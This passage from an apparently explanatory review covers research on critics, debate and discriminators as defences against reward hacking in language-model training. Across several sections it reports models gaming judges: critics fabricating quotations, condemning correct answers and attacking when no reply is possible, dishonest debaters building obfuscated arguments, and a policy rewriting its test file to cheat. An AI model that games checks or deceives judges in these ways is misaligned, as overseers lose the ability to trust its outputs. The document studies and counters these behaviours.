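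Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding the limit. All three limits gave similar accuracy. The critic often identified steps the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It used bold type and capital letters, and was more aggressive at the 150-word limit than at the shorter ones.

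The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did later, because its reward of 1 − r gives it nothing for confirming a correct answer. A prompt that told it to find the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. Training also overrode a prompt that told the generator to give wrong answers, and the generator's accuracy recovered to about the usual peak.

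Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. But they consider reward hacking by the critic one of the main drawbacks of the method. The word limit that curbs this hacking may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which the judge will then miss.

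Explaining mistakes to this judge was hard even when the researchers trained only the critic, using the answer key, in a separate experiment. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong with reasonable accuracy, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict instead.

In a preliminary experiment, they also replaced the critic with a comparison. They gave the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy exploited this judge faster than one that assessed a single solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Showing a judge two responses therefore doesn't protect against exploitation the way a critic does.

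### Weaker judges and a study in which hacking worsened

Kenton and colleagues tested how much the judge's ability mattered by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this weaker judge quickly without a critic and more slowly with one. Adding a third turn, in which the generator answered the critique, helped further and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the standard judge and a critic. The debates were poor. The critic fabricated quotations from the solution, and the generator replied with capital letters and accusations.

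Debate may help only when the judge is capable enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer. Debate produced better results only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar training experiment at about the same time and found that hacking got worse. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. Even so, the generator's accuracy kept rising.

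Both can happen at once because the generator learns from the difference in reward between its right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.4, and a more aggressive critic lowers these averages to 0.5 and 0.1. The judge then rejects half of the correct answers, but the difference shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.4. The generator would stop learning if the critic became so persuasive that both averages fell to zero.

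Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy in the other study could already solve most of its problems before training, so its developers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because critics at DeepMind also overwhelmed the judge until the researchers imposed word limits, and 768 tokens, nearly 600 words, leaves far more room to overwhelm a judge than 150 words. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which reward the critic only for rejections and give it the last word.

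### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Using a critic that doesn't train could avoid some of this trouble, but it may not improve on using the judge alone. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train with the generator.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no clear benefit from optimising the critic. Instead of training, it used best-of-n sampling, which takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, puzzle and formal-proof problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. On the coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding ordinary critiques removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference.

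The two results are compatible. Choosing the best of 20 solutions shifts the distribution by only 2.0 nats, and a fixed critic may catch most flaws after a shift that small. A long training run gives the generator time to learn which flaws the critic misses.

### False objections to philosophical arguments

In mathematics, a judge can often settle a disputed step by calculating. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective fields, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive.

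Suppose the generator writes LMCA's argument about Aunt Dahlia, and the critic falsely objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated this objection highly, and a judge like it would reward the critic almost as much for the false objection as for the correct one. The critic could then use the same objection against other arguments that don't have this flaw. A word limit could make this worse, since the correct objection in LMCA is much longer than the false one.

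DeepMind's researchers noticed the collapse in their runs without word limits because they had the answer key. With essays on free will, a developer would see only that the critic was winning most debates, which would also happen if the critic were good and the essays were bad. To find out which was happening, the developer could have experts rate samples of the critiques throughout training, as experts did for LMCA. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge as the gold standard for such tasks. That would be cheaper, but the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments fooled a stronger judge too.

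### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest critic can lose to a bad argument even when the judge is careful. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, to illustrate the problem. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by citing a primality test. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works. A judge might see through this trick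 because factoring is well known to be hard, but the physics arguments contained no such clue.

Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If a dishonest argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks one random step will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, compared with 100% of the time for a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate that avoids this problem for some arguments. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. An estimator who suspects a hidden flaw can give every subclaim a low probability, and wins if the prover can't identify a probability that is wrong. They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest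 prover without using much more computation than the prover.

However, the method rejects some sound arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 independent premises. If each is 99% likely, the chance that all hold is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, but at 95% each it falls to 36%. Few people can tell 99% confidence from 95% on a question of ethics. By contrast, if any one of three independent considerations is enough to establish the conclusion, lowering each from 80% to 70% reduces the conclusion's probability only from 99% to 97%. The researchers think people should distrust arguments like the first anyway when the judgments behind them are imprecise. Long philosophical arguments in which every premise is contested would therefore fail, even when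 they are correct.

These theorems describe ideal play, which training may not reach. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. They had only a billion parameters each, so the result may not apply to much more capable models.

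### A critic whose objection someone can check

A critic can't win by bluffing if something other than the judge's impression decides whether its objection is true. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) trained a generator to write short biographies and a critic to name one claim in each that was likely to be false. An automatic checker then compared the claim with Wikipedia. The critic received a reward of 1 and the generator 0 if the claim was false, and the reverse if it was true.

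A biography is fully correct only if its least reliable claim is true, so if a critic always finds that claim, there is no need to check the others. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people not used in training.

| Source of reward | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
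| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check of every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| Check of the critic's claim | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

Using the critic gave only a small lead over checking every claim, but it required less than a fifth of the checks. The checker had to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones for a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of true claims fell slightly below that of the original model.

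With a fixed critic instead of a trained one, the smaller generator reached about the same share of true claims, but partly by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 true claims on average, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training. In programming, where the critic proposed test cases, the share of tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds for the fixed critic but stayed above 39% for the trained one.

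In the warfarin example, a critic could flag the claim that aspirin is a safe substitute, and a checker could look it up in a drug reference. Likewise, a critic of a legal answer could flag a citation that might be invented. For an essay on free will, a checker could confirm that a philosopher held the view the essay attributes to them, but not that an objection to that view succeeds.

### Learning from demonstrations

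The adaptive part of training can also be a classifier that learns what good work looks like. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a text is a human demonstration rather than the policy's output. The discriminator kept training alongside the policy. Nobody had to label rejected responses, because the policy's latest outputs served as the negative examples. The reward was

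reward = (1 if the output passes a check, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's probability. If a feature appears in a share h of the demonstrations and a share p of the policy's outputs, the best possible discriminator that sees only this feature gives

D = h / (h + p)

A policy that overuses a trick therefore lowers its own reward for that trick. In one experiment, about 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than 50% of the stories by a policy trained on a judge's verdicts alone. If the policy's rate were 50%, an ominous story would get a D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story would get 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64.

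The clearest test of reward hacking used arithmetic puzzles in which the policy could rewrite the file that tested its answer. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated this way. Without the discriminator, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the policy.

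In story writing, where a language model's preference served as the check, the policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on that judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but less varied stories. When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. The researchers avoided this by giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

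For conceptual questions, the demonstrations could be essays by good philosophers. But the discriminator learns to recognise authorship, which is a confound in LMCA and in the legal pairs. It would penalise the phrases and fallacies a model often uses, but also any good argument that philosophers rarely make. On its own, it is also unlikely to distinguish good reasoning from bad very well. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy to fix faulty programs with the discriminator as the only reward, the policy learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but it did not fix any more of the programs.
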